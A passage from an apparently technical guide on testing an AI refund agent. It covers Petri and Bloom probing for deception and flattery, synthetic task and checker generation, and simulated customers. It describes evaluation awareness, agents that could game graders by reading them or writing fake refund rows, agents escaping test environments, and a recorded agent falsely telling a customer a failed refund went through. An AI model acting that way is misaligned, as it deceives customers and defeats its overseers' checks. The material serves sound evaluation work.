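3. Move the current date forward. A refund may turn into an escalation, but an escalation must never turn into a refund.

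One existing case can produce dozens of such comparisons. But an agent's decisions can vary between runs, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the wording mattered. If the agent decides correctly in 90% of trials with either wording, one trial of each will disagree 18% of the time. The team should run both versions repeatedly and compare how often the agent grants the refund.

Metamorphic tests can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. An agent that escalates every request satisfies all three relations, so the shop still needs some cases with known answers.

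### Probing for a named behaviour

A team may worry that its agent has a tendency no single rule describes, such as making exceptions for customers who plead. The team can name the behaviour and use a model to test for it. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this, Petri and Bloom, which it built to test models for deception, flattery and other worrying behaviour.

Petri tests models in a broad range of situations. People describe each situation in a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, and a judge model scores each conversation on many qualities and picks out the worst ones for people to read. For the first release, in October 2025, Anthropic tried 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

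*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour in depth. First, a model expands the user's description of the behaviour into a fuller account of what to look for. It then writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour and acts them out with the model under test, playing both the user and the tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Petri Bloom*, users can edit the output of each stage, so a team can correct unrealistic scenarios before running them.

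Nobody knows how often a model really shows a given behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues created models with known quirks. They instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and hid these instructions from Bloom's judge. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered, and clearly told the two apart for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, but a quirk a model has been told to show is probably easier to find than a weak tendency of its own.

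Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the judges they tried, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

A low elicitation rate can also mean that the model running the conversations is bad at provoking the behaviour. For the enthusiasm quirk, most models that ran the conversations produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered and unaltered models' average scores, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only 1 point. A team should therefore compare rates only if it obtained them with the same models and settings.

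A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, along with more realistic seed instructions. Together, these reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops Petri. In version 3.0, according to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real instructions and agent harness. (A later section compares Petri's rankings of models with those from replayed conversations.)

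Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom a poor choice for checking whether an agent completed a task, because its judge may not be able to determine this and its tools are simulated. The shop could use Bloom to test whether pleading sways the agent, but should check the actual refunds in a test database.

### Where synthetic inputs fail

Models are poor at imitating specialised documents. *AI Evals* gives the examples of legal filings, medical records and technical forms, where generated versions often lack the quirks that cause trouble. The shop would have this problem if customers attached couriers' damage reports. A generated report would probably be tidy and complete, but a real one may be half filled in or refer to the wrong parcel. The team would need at least some real reports to work from.

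Generated messages can also misrepresent people the model has learned little about. *AI Evals* warns about dialects, languages with little written material, and under-represented groups, which a model may stereotype. If the shop asks for messages in a regional dialect that nobody on the team speaks, the team can't tell whether they are realistic. Good results on those messages may show only that the agent can handle another model's imitation of the dialect.

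A synthetic suite can't show how common a failure is, because its designers decide how often each kind of request appears. Suppose the refund agent fails on half of all vague messages and on no others. A third of the 72 combinations are vague, so the agent fails on 17% of them. If only 5% of real customers write vaguely, it will fail in 2.5% of live sessions. Petri has the same limitation. Anthropic notes that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could provoke a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". The shop can correct its proportions only by counting real messages, and *AI Evals* recommends comparing synthetic examples with real ones as soon as there are any.

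## Generating tasks together with their environments and checkers

A generated message works as a test only if the agent can fulfill the request in it and a checker can verify whether the agent did. If the message is a complaint about a kettle that isn't in the order records, and the checker requires a refund, every agent fails. If the record lists the kettle at 46 dollars and the checker requires a refund of 64, an agent that refunds the right amount fails too. Both failures count as agent mistakes in the suite's score.

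Such defects can account for much of a generated suite's apparent difficulty. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) generated 350 office-work tasks and called a task hard if Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 on it. Three rounds of repairs, which also discarded 70 tasks, reduced the share of hard tasks from 57% to 39%. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143 even though the set shrank, so the repairs must have made at least about 38 tasks easy.

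Recent systems therefore build the instruction, the environment and the checker together. Several find a working solution before writing the instruction, an approach called reverse synthesis.

### Working backwards from a chain of tool calls

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, start from over 200,000 recorded agent sessions. Many of these used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services such as Gmail and Slack. The system then works in six steps:

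1. Link the tools. A program examines each pair of consecutive calls in the recordings. It adds a data link if the second call uses a value that the first returned, and a state link if the second reads or changes an object that the first changed. If a call fails and the agent succeeds with a different tool, it adds a retry link.
2. Build the environments. The program groups closely linked tools into 804 environments. Only 181 of these contain a tool that can change anything, and only they get a newly built database. The rest reuse results from the recordings.
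3. Execute a chain. The program runs one tool, follows a link to another and runs that, considering only tools whose inputs it can fill from earlier results or the current state. If a call fails, it restores the previous state and tries a different tool.
4. Write the instruction. A language model turns the chain and its effects into a request that mentions neither the tools nor their order.
5. Derive the checks. These cover the final state, important states along the way, and values that the results must contain.
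6. Replay the chain. The program restores the initial state and runs everything again. It keeps the task only if every check passes.

In step 3, the program prefers links that are common in the recordings. The weight of a link from call $i$ to call $j$ is

$$w(i,j) = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ counts how often call $i$ occurs and $N_{ij}$ how often $j$ comes directly after it. If get_order occurs 200 times and issue_refund follows it 50 times, the weight is 0.25. Two calls may also share a value by coincidence, such as a limit of 10 search results. To avoid false data links, the program requires that the value really came from the earlier call's output.

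Other generators ask a language model which tools belong together. When Dong and colleagues replaced their recorded links with a model's judgements, the agent trained on the resulting data scored 37.8% instead of 45.8% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office workflows. This is good evidence for using recorded links in training data, but only indirect evidence that they produce better tests.

The replay gives every task a reference solution, a known sequence of actions that passes all its checks. But the replay doesn't use the instruction. If the model leaves out of the instruction which of two orders the customer means, the sequence still passes, even though an agent would have to guess.

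Dong and colleagues added human review when they used the system to make tests. They made harder versions of two benchmarks: 300 tasks based on AutomationBench and 98 based on the banking part of τ³-bench. Three experts reviewed every candidate task and its checks over two days, and a task needed approval from two of them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.2% on the original AutomationBench and 26.3% on the harder version. The new tasks need more tool calls, which probably explains much of the drop. Some defects may remain, because each expert reviewed at least 398 tasks and would have had less than two and a half minutes per task in two eight-hour days.

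### A refund task from tool chain to checker

The shop can build a task for its refund agent in the same way. Suppose that verify_identity returns the numbers of the customer's orders, and that the date in the environment is 20 March 2026. The team executes this chain:

| Call | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | Email and postcode, from the customer's message | Verified; orders 6120 and 6133 |
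| get_order | Order 6120, from verify_identity | Desk lamp, 38 dollars, delivered 2 March, card ending 7702 |
| issue_refund | Order, amount and card, from get_order | Refund of 38 dollars |
| get_order | Order 6120, which issue_refund has changed | Status: refunded |

Data links connect the first three calls, and a state link connects the refund to the final lookup. The team includes order 6133, a floor lamp for 85 dollars, because the agent sometimes refunds the wrong order.

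A model then writes the message: "My desk lamp won't stop flickering and I'd like my money back. I'm at tomas@example.com, postcode 97214." The message doesn't need an order number because the agent can get it from verify_identity. ToolSpace likewise requires every input in a chain to come from the instruction, the initial state or an earlier result.

The state check requires exactly one refund, $38 for order 6120 to the card ending in 7702, with no escalation and no other changes. The trace check requires a successful identity check before any call to issue_refund. The output check requires the reply to give the correct amount. The reference solution consists of the four calls and a suitable reply.

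A checker that accepted everything would pass the replay. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, therefore also test their checkers on wrong solutions, such as ones that skip a step or enter an incorrect value. The shop could try these six runs:

| Run | Correct verdict | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | None |
| Opens the floor lamp's order first, then continues correctly | Pass | None |
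| Promises a refund but never issues it | Fail | State |
| Refunds the floor lamp instead | Fail | State |
| Tries issue_refund before verify_identity, then continues correctly | Fail | Trace |
| Refunds 38 dollars but tells the customer 85 | Fail | Output |

The run that opens the floor lamp's order is there to catch a checker that requires the exact chain of calls.

Reverse synthesis can also produce tasks whose required outcome violates the policy the agent must follow, because a tool call can succeed even when the shop forbids the action. If issue_refund also works on old orders, the generator could produce a task with a checker that requires a refund for a lamp delivered on 2 February, 46 days earlier. The team has to work out the correct outcome from the policy, and in this case the agent should escalate.

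### Where the environments come from

ToolSpace needs recordings of tools in use, from which it takes links between tools. Rebuilding a recorded session as a test is a different task, covered later. Other generators start from different material. *Agent-World* (2026) uses service descriptions, and *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of phone screens.

| System | Starting material | Environment | Main checks on a task | Purpose |
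|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSpace | Recorded tool calls | Recorded results, with databases where needed | Replay | Training, plus two test sets |
| CrossEnv | Descriptions of services and skills | Matching databases for several services | Replay, wrong solutions, five agent attempts | Training |
| Agent-World | Descriptions of services, tools and products | Databases built from web data | Five agent attempts | Training |
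| AutoGym | A short description of a field, or an agent's past failures | Databases built around a planned solution | Recomputed answer, search for other valid answers | Training, but tested mainly as evaluation |
| PhoneWorld | Screenshots and recordings of phone apps | Mock Android apps | Match between request, app content and checker | Training and evaluation |

When a task involves several services, their records have to agree. Yu and colleagues give the example of a hotel whose address differs between a booking service and a map. CrossEnv finds connections through things that several services handle, such as people, cities and hotels, and corrects conflicting records before it runs the reference solution. The shop would need this step if its agent could also consult a courier's tracking system, because the correct result would be unclear if one database had a delivery date of 2 March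 and the other had 2 February.

In *Agent-World*, one agent collects data from the web and another writes the tools, along with tests for each tool. *Agent-World* keeps any tool that passes more than half of its tests. This may be good enough for training, but in a test suite, a tool that fails four of its ten tests would make the refund agent look worse than it is.

AutoGym plans the solution before it builds anything. The plan, or blueprint, states which records lead to the answer, which misleading records to add, and what the checker should require. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his suppliers in Asia are "hitting the mark". The agent has to find the 96 relevant deliveries, calculate that 78 of them (81.25%) arrived on time, and compare that rate with the correct target of 90%. The database also contains an 85% target for something else. Noronha and colleagues compute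 the expected answer by running the planned solution on the finished database, so a mistake in the model's original numbers doesn't end up in the checker.

PhoneWorld uses a coding agent to build imitations of popular apps, prioritising the pages people visit most. The system then writes each task and its checker from the same app content. For example, one task asks the agent to find "Project Group" in the messaging app QQ and mark it as a favourite. The checker looks in the app's database for a favourite of type "group" with number 4. As published, it doesn't check for unwanted changes, so an agent that marked every group as a favourite would also pass. The imitations are also incomplete. In an audit of four apps, the pages whose main function worked accounted for 73% of recorded page visits, and tests in these apps cannot cover the other pages.

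### Using a training generator to make tests

Most of these systems are for training agents, and some mistakes are acceptable in training data. One faulty task among thousands probably has little effect on the trained model, but one faulty case in a suite of 20 can change the score by five percentage points, so the human review of ToolSpace's test sets is important. PhoneWorld similarly has a pool of 7,936 generated tasks but an audited benchmark of only 120.

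Training also calls for a particular range of difficulty. ToolSpace, CrossEnv and Agent-World all use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times. It compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

(In practice, a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) A positive $A_i$ makes the actions in that attempt more likely. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A test suite, however, needs both regression tests that the agent should always pass and capability tests, some of which it may never have passed.

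A team can't use the same tasks to train and test a model, because good results might then show only that the model memorized them. Before generating any training tasks, Dong and colleagues removed recordings that overlapped with their benchmarks.

### How solvability filters remove hard tasks

Replaying a solution can't show whether an agent could find one from the instruction. CrossEnv therefore has an agent attempt each task five times and keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of keeping the task is

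$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4.$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no successes and of exactly one success. This filter removes every impossible task, but it also removes most of the hard ones. ToolSpace instead keeps only tasks that a model solves once or twice in 16 attempts for its reinforcement learning stage.

| Agent's success rate on the task | Chance of passing CrossEnv's filter | Chance of passing ToolSpace's filter |
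|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 60% |
| 30% | 47% | 10% |
| 80% | 99% | Almost 0% |

Suppose a generator produces 100 tasks at each of these three success rates. The agent's average success rate on all 300 is 40%. CrossEnv's filter keeps about 154 tasks, only 8 of them from the hardest group, and the agent's average on the kept tasks is 61%. A team that reported 61% without mentioning the filter would make its agent look much better than it is.

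Filtered tasks can still be hard for some models. *Agent-World* also requires two successes in five attempts, yet a strong model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, solved most of its final tasks only once in ten attempts. The candidate tasks may have been very hard to begin with, or the system may have made them harder after filtering. A filter's effect depends on which agent makes the attempts, and Yu and colleagues don't name the agent they used.

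Filters like this also let through checkers that are too lenient. If a checker accepts any reply, all five attempts succeed and the task stays in the set. Only running the checker on a wrong solution can reveal the problem.

A better approach is to measure solvability and difficulty separately. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) runs six attempts at each computer-use task and gives the agent a hint in three of them. A success with a hint shows that the task is possible, while the attempts without hints show how hard it is. The checker, a model judge and an agent that inspects the environment must also agree on the verdict for each attempt. GPT-6-Astra solved only about 60% of the 341 tasks that passed all the checks.

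AutoGym doesn't repair a valid task just because agents fail it. Human inspectors checked every task in its office-work set. After repairs, 39% of these tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% were hard for the weaker gpt-oss-120b. Both models should fail a broken task, so the gap suggests that many of the tasks measure real ability. Likewise, if the shop's agent never completes the desk lamp task, but the reference solution passes and a colleague can complete the task from the message alone, it belongs among the capability tests.

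### Resets, isolation and hidden graders

PhoneWorld restores a saved snapshot of the app's data before each task so that every trial starts in a fresh environment. Wang and colleagues generate their starting states with a program and keep only those that are identical across two separate runs. The shop can test its own reset by running the desk lamp solution twice. The reset has failed if, at the start of the second run, the order still has the status "refunded" or the clock has not gone back to 20 March.

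The environment must also be isolated from real systems. In 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their test environments. PhoneWorld's apps run in offline emulators with invented data, and even their search functions use only local content. The refund agent's test copy should have no credentials for the live payment service and no network connection to it, so that a setup mistake cannot send anyone money.

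Recorded results keep an agent away from live services, but they cover only calls somebody has already made. If the agent words a search differently, there may be no stored answer, and a sensible approach could fail. Tools backed by a working database avoid this problem because they can answer new requests.

Finally, the agent must not be able to read or change the grader. Noronha and colleagues give agents only the request and access to the environment, and hide the blueprint, the expected answer and the checker's criteria. Hiding these is especially important when agents can run code, as in the purchasing example, because they could find an expected answer stored in the same database. The shop should keep its checks on a separate system and run them on a copy of the database after the trial ends. The agent also shouldn't have direct write access to the refunds table, because it could then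 add a row for 38 dollars and pass the state check without making a payment.

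## Simulating the user in a conversation

The customer in the kettle case gives her order number, email address and postcode in her first message, so the agent never has to ask her anything. Many customers leave something out. When the agent asks for the missing information, the test needs someone to reply as the customer.

Customer replies written in advance may not fit what the agent asks. A second reply of "60614" works if the agent has asked for a postcode, but makes no sense if it has asked whether the customer would prefer a replacement. In that case, the rest of the conversation only tests how the agent handles a confused customer. Recorded conversations have the same weakness, because the customer was answering a different agent's questions.

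A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer and replies to the agent. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, contain the customer's goal and manner, the facts the customer knows, rules for when to reveal them, and a condition for ending the conversation.

### From τ-bench to τ²-bench

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play each customer based on a short paragraph. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The model playing her receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. The model's wording varies between runs, so repeated trials test the agent on different versions of the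 same request.

The simulated user's instructions have to settle every choice that affects the database. If they don't mention a payment method, the refund may go to a card in one trial and a gift card in the next. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task over 40 times and checked the ones that the agent rarely solved. Even so, typos or ambiguities in the instructions caused 4 of the 40 failures they examined. Some gaps go unnoticed for longer, such as the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 used to help a customer in an airline task, which it failed as a result.

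Simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which customers can also use tools. In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't touch the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings. The customer then calls a tool that reads the state of a simulated phone, and describes the result in its own words. The agent passes if the phone has service at the end. Agents succeeded less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled the phone themselves, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini.

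τ²-bench also divides the instructions into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. Standing rules tell the model to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and use a tool only when the agent asks. It can end the conversation because it has reached its goal, because the agent has transferred it to a human, or because its instructions don't cover the situation. The last of these helps a team find gaps in its test cases.

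Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. They found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Mistakes made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, lists ending the conversation too early and forgetting constraints as common mistakes. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated user's tools, since a model that can read the phone's state has less to make up. But they did not try giving the simulated user tools in the retail or airline tasks, so the difference could also come from the tasks themselves.

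### A simulated customer for one refund

The shop's team read the agent's traces and found that it sometimes refunds the wrong order when a customer has several. To test this, the team creates a customer who has bought the same model of toaster twice. Order 7188 is a silver toaster for 48 dollars, delivered on 27 February. Order 7203 is a red one, bought on sale for 39 dollars and delivered on 14 March. The date is 20 March, so both orders are within the 30-day limit.

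| Part | Instructions to the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get your money back for the silver toaster, which has stopped heating. You don't want a replacement |
| Facts you know | You are Marta Ruiz, marta@example.com, postcode 73301. The red toaster is a gift for your brother and works. The silver one's order number is 7188 |
| Facts you don't know | The delivery dates, the prices and the shop's refund policy |
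| When to reveal them | In your first message, say only that your toaster has stopped working and you want a refund. Give your email and postcode when the agent asks for them. Say which toaster it is, or give the order number, only if the agent asks. If the agent names the wrong toaster, correct it |
| Manner | Brief and slightly impatient. You answer the question and add nothing |
| Stop when | The agent says it has issued a refund, hands you to a colleague, or refuses |

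The correct result is one refund of 48 dollars for order 7188. The agent has to notice that there are two toasters and ask which one is broken. An agent that assumes the user means the most recent order fails, because it refunds 39 dollars for a toaster that works.

Suppose the simulated user instead opens with "Hi! The toaster from order 7188 has stopped working, could I please get a refund?" The same careless agent checks her identity, opens order 7188, refunds 48 dollars and passes. The test was meant to check whether the agent asks, but the customer's message made asking unnecessary, and the final database doesn't show this.

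A few lines of code can catch it by checking whether the customer mentions "7188" or "silver" before the agent asks. The team could also borrow from τ²-bench and move the order number from the instructions to a simulated inbox, which the customer opens only when the agent asks for the number.

### How often simulators break their instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how well seven models followed their instructions when simulating users. The agent was always GPT-5.5, and the 375 tasks came from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several criteria based on the simulated user's instructions, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. A simulated user had to meet every criterion to pass.

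Changing the simulated user moved the agent's average score from 64% to 80%. Of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, 24% contained a violation by the simulated user. The most common violation was revealing information too early, which happened 480 times. This lowered the agent's success rate by 4 points on average, but the effect was not consistent. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user had revealed information too early. Perhaps few of these tasks depend on the agent thinking to ask a question, as the toaster case does.

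Some violations are worse than saying too much. In one telecom conversation, the simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. All seven models broke their instructions more often in telecom than in any other domain. Barres and colleagues found the opposite, so giving the simulated user tools does not guarantee that it will follow its instructions.

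The grading was imperfect too. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user skipped an action the solution required, but 23 of them still met every criterion. Each simulated user also attempted each task only once.

### Comparisons with people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate and how closely simulators resemble people, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer fell in between.

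They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of these tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. To compare people with simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues averaged the gaps between the two success rates:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

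where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of people's conversations at that level. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each group.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
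| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant across all ages and after accounting for education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A shop that tests only with simulated users would have no sign that its agent serves some customers much worse than others.

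Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. With people, the agent succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but in only 39% of attempts at tasks it had passed in three of the five. Chance explains part of the first result. An agent with a 20% success rate still fails five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of those tasks would have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs. Chance doesn't explain the gap on the moderate tasks well, but each difficulty level contained only three tasks.

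The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The customer caused 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood things or did only part of the task. A team that studies only simulated failures may therefore focus on the agent's tool calls and overlook how the agent handles misunderstandings.

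A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better when most general-purpose models simulated the user, up to 77.8%. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number.

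Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe how customers talk, one compares success rates, and one compares customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing separate groups of people with each other gave 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

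More encouragingly, the best simulators were nearly as close to people as different groups of people were to each other. The average gap in success rates was 9.6 points between GPT-4o and people, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1's gap with people was 17.2 points. However, the study kept only conversations in which a model judged that the participant had played the role well. This may have removed some of the confusion that Seshadri and colleagues found, and made people look more like simulators.

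### Whether a faulty simulator gets noticed

A team that can't afford hundreds of participants might rely on a published method for scoring simulators. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods detect faults in simulated users. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. For each session, they ran one normal simulated user and one with a deliberate fault, such as stating every requirement at the start, approving broken work, or favouring one agent. A method counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty user lower than the normal one.

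The methods from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six of ten faults. VISTA's detected five, and the behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index detected none. All four missed favouritism, the fault that most directly distorts a comparison of agents. In about 99% of comparisons, VISTA's measures gave the higher score to the simulated user that approved broken work.

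Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' method detected all ten faults, but they chose the faults themselves and designed the method with the other methods' failures in mind. It was much better at comparing large groups of conversations than at identifying individual bad conversations. When the threshold was set to accept 5% of conversations with a changed goal, constraint, style, language or role, its best measure accepted only 10% of normal ones. For the toaster case, searching directly for the order number takes less work and is more reliable than using a general score for realism.

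Real simulators approve bad work even without a planted fault. In one session, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files, while another delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Comparing two versions of an agent

Defenders of simulated users can accept most of this and still argue that a shop doesn't need to know its agent's exact success rate with customers, only whether the new version is better than the old one. They can add that a simulator lets the shop test this cheaply and as often as it likes. Testing two versions on 20 cases with eight trials each takes 320 conversations. Jain and Sandhu report a cost of 1.75 cents per conversation for Gemma-31B, one of the models that followed its instructions best, so simulating the customer in all 320 would cost under 6 dollars.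 Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, so people would need about 50 hours for the same test.

The argument works if the simulator's errors cancel out. Suppose version $v$ succeeds with real customers at rate $q_v$. Simulator $s$ shifts every version's rate by $b_s$ and this particular version's by a further $d_{v,s}$. The difference the team measures between versions A and B is then

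$$(q_B + b_s + d_{B,s}) - (q_A + b_s + d_{A,s}) = (q_B - q_A) + (d_{B,s} - d_{A,s}).$$

The general shift $b_s$ disappears, so a simulator that makes everything look easier does no harm, but the second bracket remains. Suppose version A asks which toaster is broken, and the shop tells version B to ask fewer questions. B does as well as A and finishes sooner when the simulated customer volunteers the order number, but it refunds the wrong toaster for real customers who don't.

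The studies by Seshadri, Jain and Zhou, Sun and their colleagues can't show how large that second bracket usually is, because each measured success rates with people, or across simulators, for essentially one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues came closest by ranking nine agents on how satisfied simulated users were and comparing this with a ranking from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The simulator from SimulatorArena scored 0.67, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, or 26 pairs, compared with the 18 expected from guessing.

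So simulators give some evidence of which agent is better, but they rank between a sixth and more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and different simulators produce different rankings. The same model also labelled satisfaction in the real and simulated sessions, which may have raised the agreement. Two versions of one agent probably differ less than two of those nine agents do, which makes them harder to rank. The defenders' claim is therefore reasonable for large differences and for rules that don't depend on how the customer talks, such as the 100-dollar limit. It is weak for small improvements, and weakest for changes to what the agent asks.

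### A procedure for the shop

1. Fix the simulator. The team records the exact model version, instructions and settings, and uses them for both versions of the agent. Otherwise a switch from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 could look like a nine-point improvement in the agent. When the provider retires the model, the team has to test the old agent again with the new simulator.
2. Audit the customer's messages. Code checks for facts revealed too early and for actions the customer claims but never took. A person reads a sample for everything else, including conversations that the agent passed. If a violation makes a trial invalid, the team repeats it whatever the result was, because repeating only the failures would raise the score.
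3. Repeat the comparison with a second simulator, preferably from a different company. If the two disagree about which version is better, the team should treat the question as open. If they agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model's habits, but both may still be more polite and talkative than customers.
4. Check a sample with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a smaller set with both easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. The shop should include people who speak the way its customers do, and give them the goal and facts without a script.

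The last step can't confirm a small improvement, because with 40 conversations per version and a success rate around 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points. But the team can still use the transcripts to find what people left out, misread or got annoyed by, and write those behaviors into the simulated user's instructions before the next comparison.

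## Turning recorded sessions into repeatable tests

A recorded session shows what a real customer wrote and how the agent failed her, while a simulated customer is only a guess at how people behave. Suppose that on 11 March 2026, a customer asks whether she can still return headphones that have stopped charging. The agent verifies her identity, opens order 8041 and sees that the 72-dollar headphones arrived on 24 February, so it tells her she can. She asks for her money back and mentions that she has since changed banks. The agent calls issue_refund, which returns an error: the card is closed and no money has been sent. The agent then tells her that it has refunded 72 dollars to her card. She thanks it and leaves.

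The team can turn this session into two kinds of test. In a full task, the team restores the shop's records to their state that day and has the new version of the agent handle the whole conversation with a simulated customer. In a decision-point continuation, the team gives a model the recorded session up to the payment error and grades only the model's next turn.

First, the team should check that the agent was at fault. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a customer service agent for food delivery that also issues refunds. They separate the model's errors from faults in its tools, written procedures and harness, and judge each session by the policy in force at the time. If issue_refund had reported success despite the closed card, the shop would need to fix the tool.

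| | Full task | Decision-point continuation |
|---|---|---|
| What the team builds | Records, working tools, a simulated customer, a checker | A cut in the session and a rubric |
| What comes from the recording | The request and the facts behind it | Everything the model reads |
| Length of a trial | A whole conversation | One turn |
| What it can detect | Whether the customer gets the right result, and new mistakes along the way | Whether a model repeats a known mistake |
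| What it misses | Behaviour that the checker does not cover | Everything after that turn, and whether the new agent would ever reach that point |

Full-task tests can miss many failures if they check only the final result. Jiang and colleagues retrained their model five times on its own failures, cutting each one off at the first wrong decision. The model's success rate on simulated tasks rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, but the share of conversations in which an inspection found a failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. They kept the training failures separate from the evaluation cases.

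### Recovering the starting state

Most work on rebuilding sessions concerns coding agents, because software projects keep earlier versions of their code. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restored each project to a fixed earlier version and rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside it, such as a live service or a private login. Only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions, about 1%, became tasks. The paper also required public, mature projects and several user messages per session, so a shop that controls its own database could probably keep a larger share.

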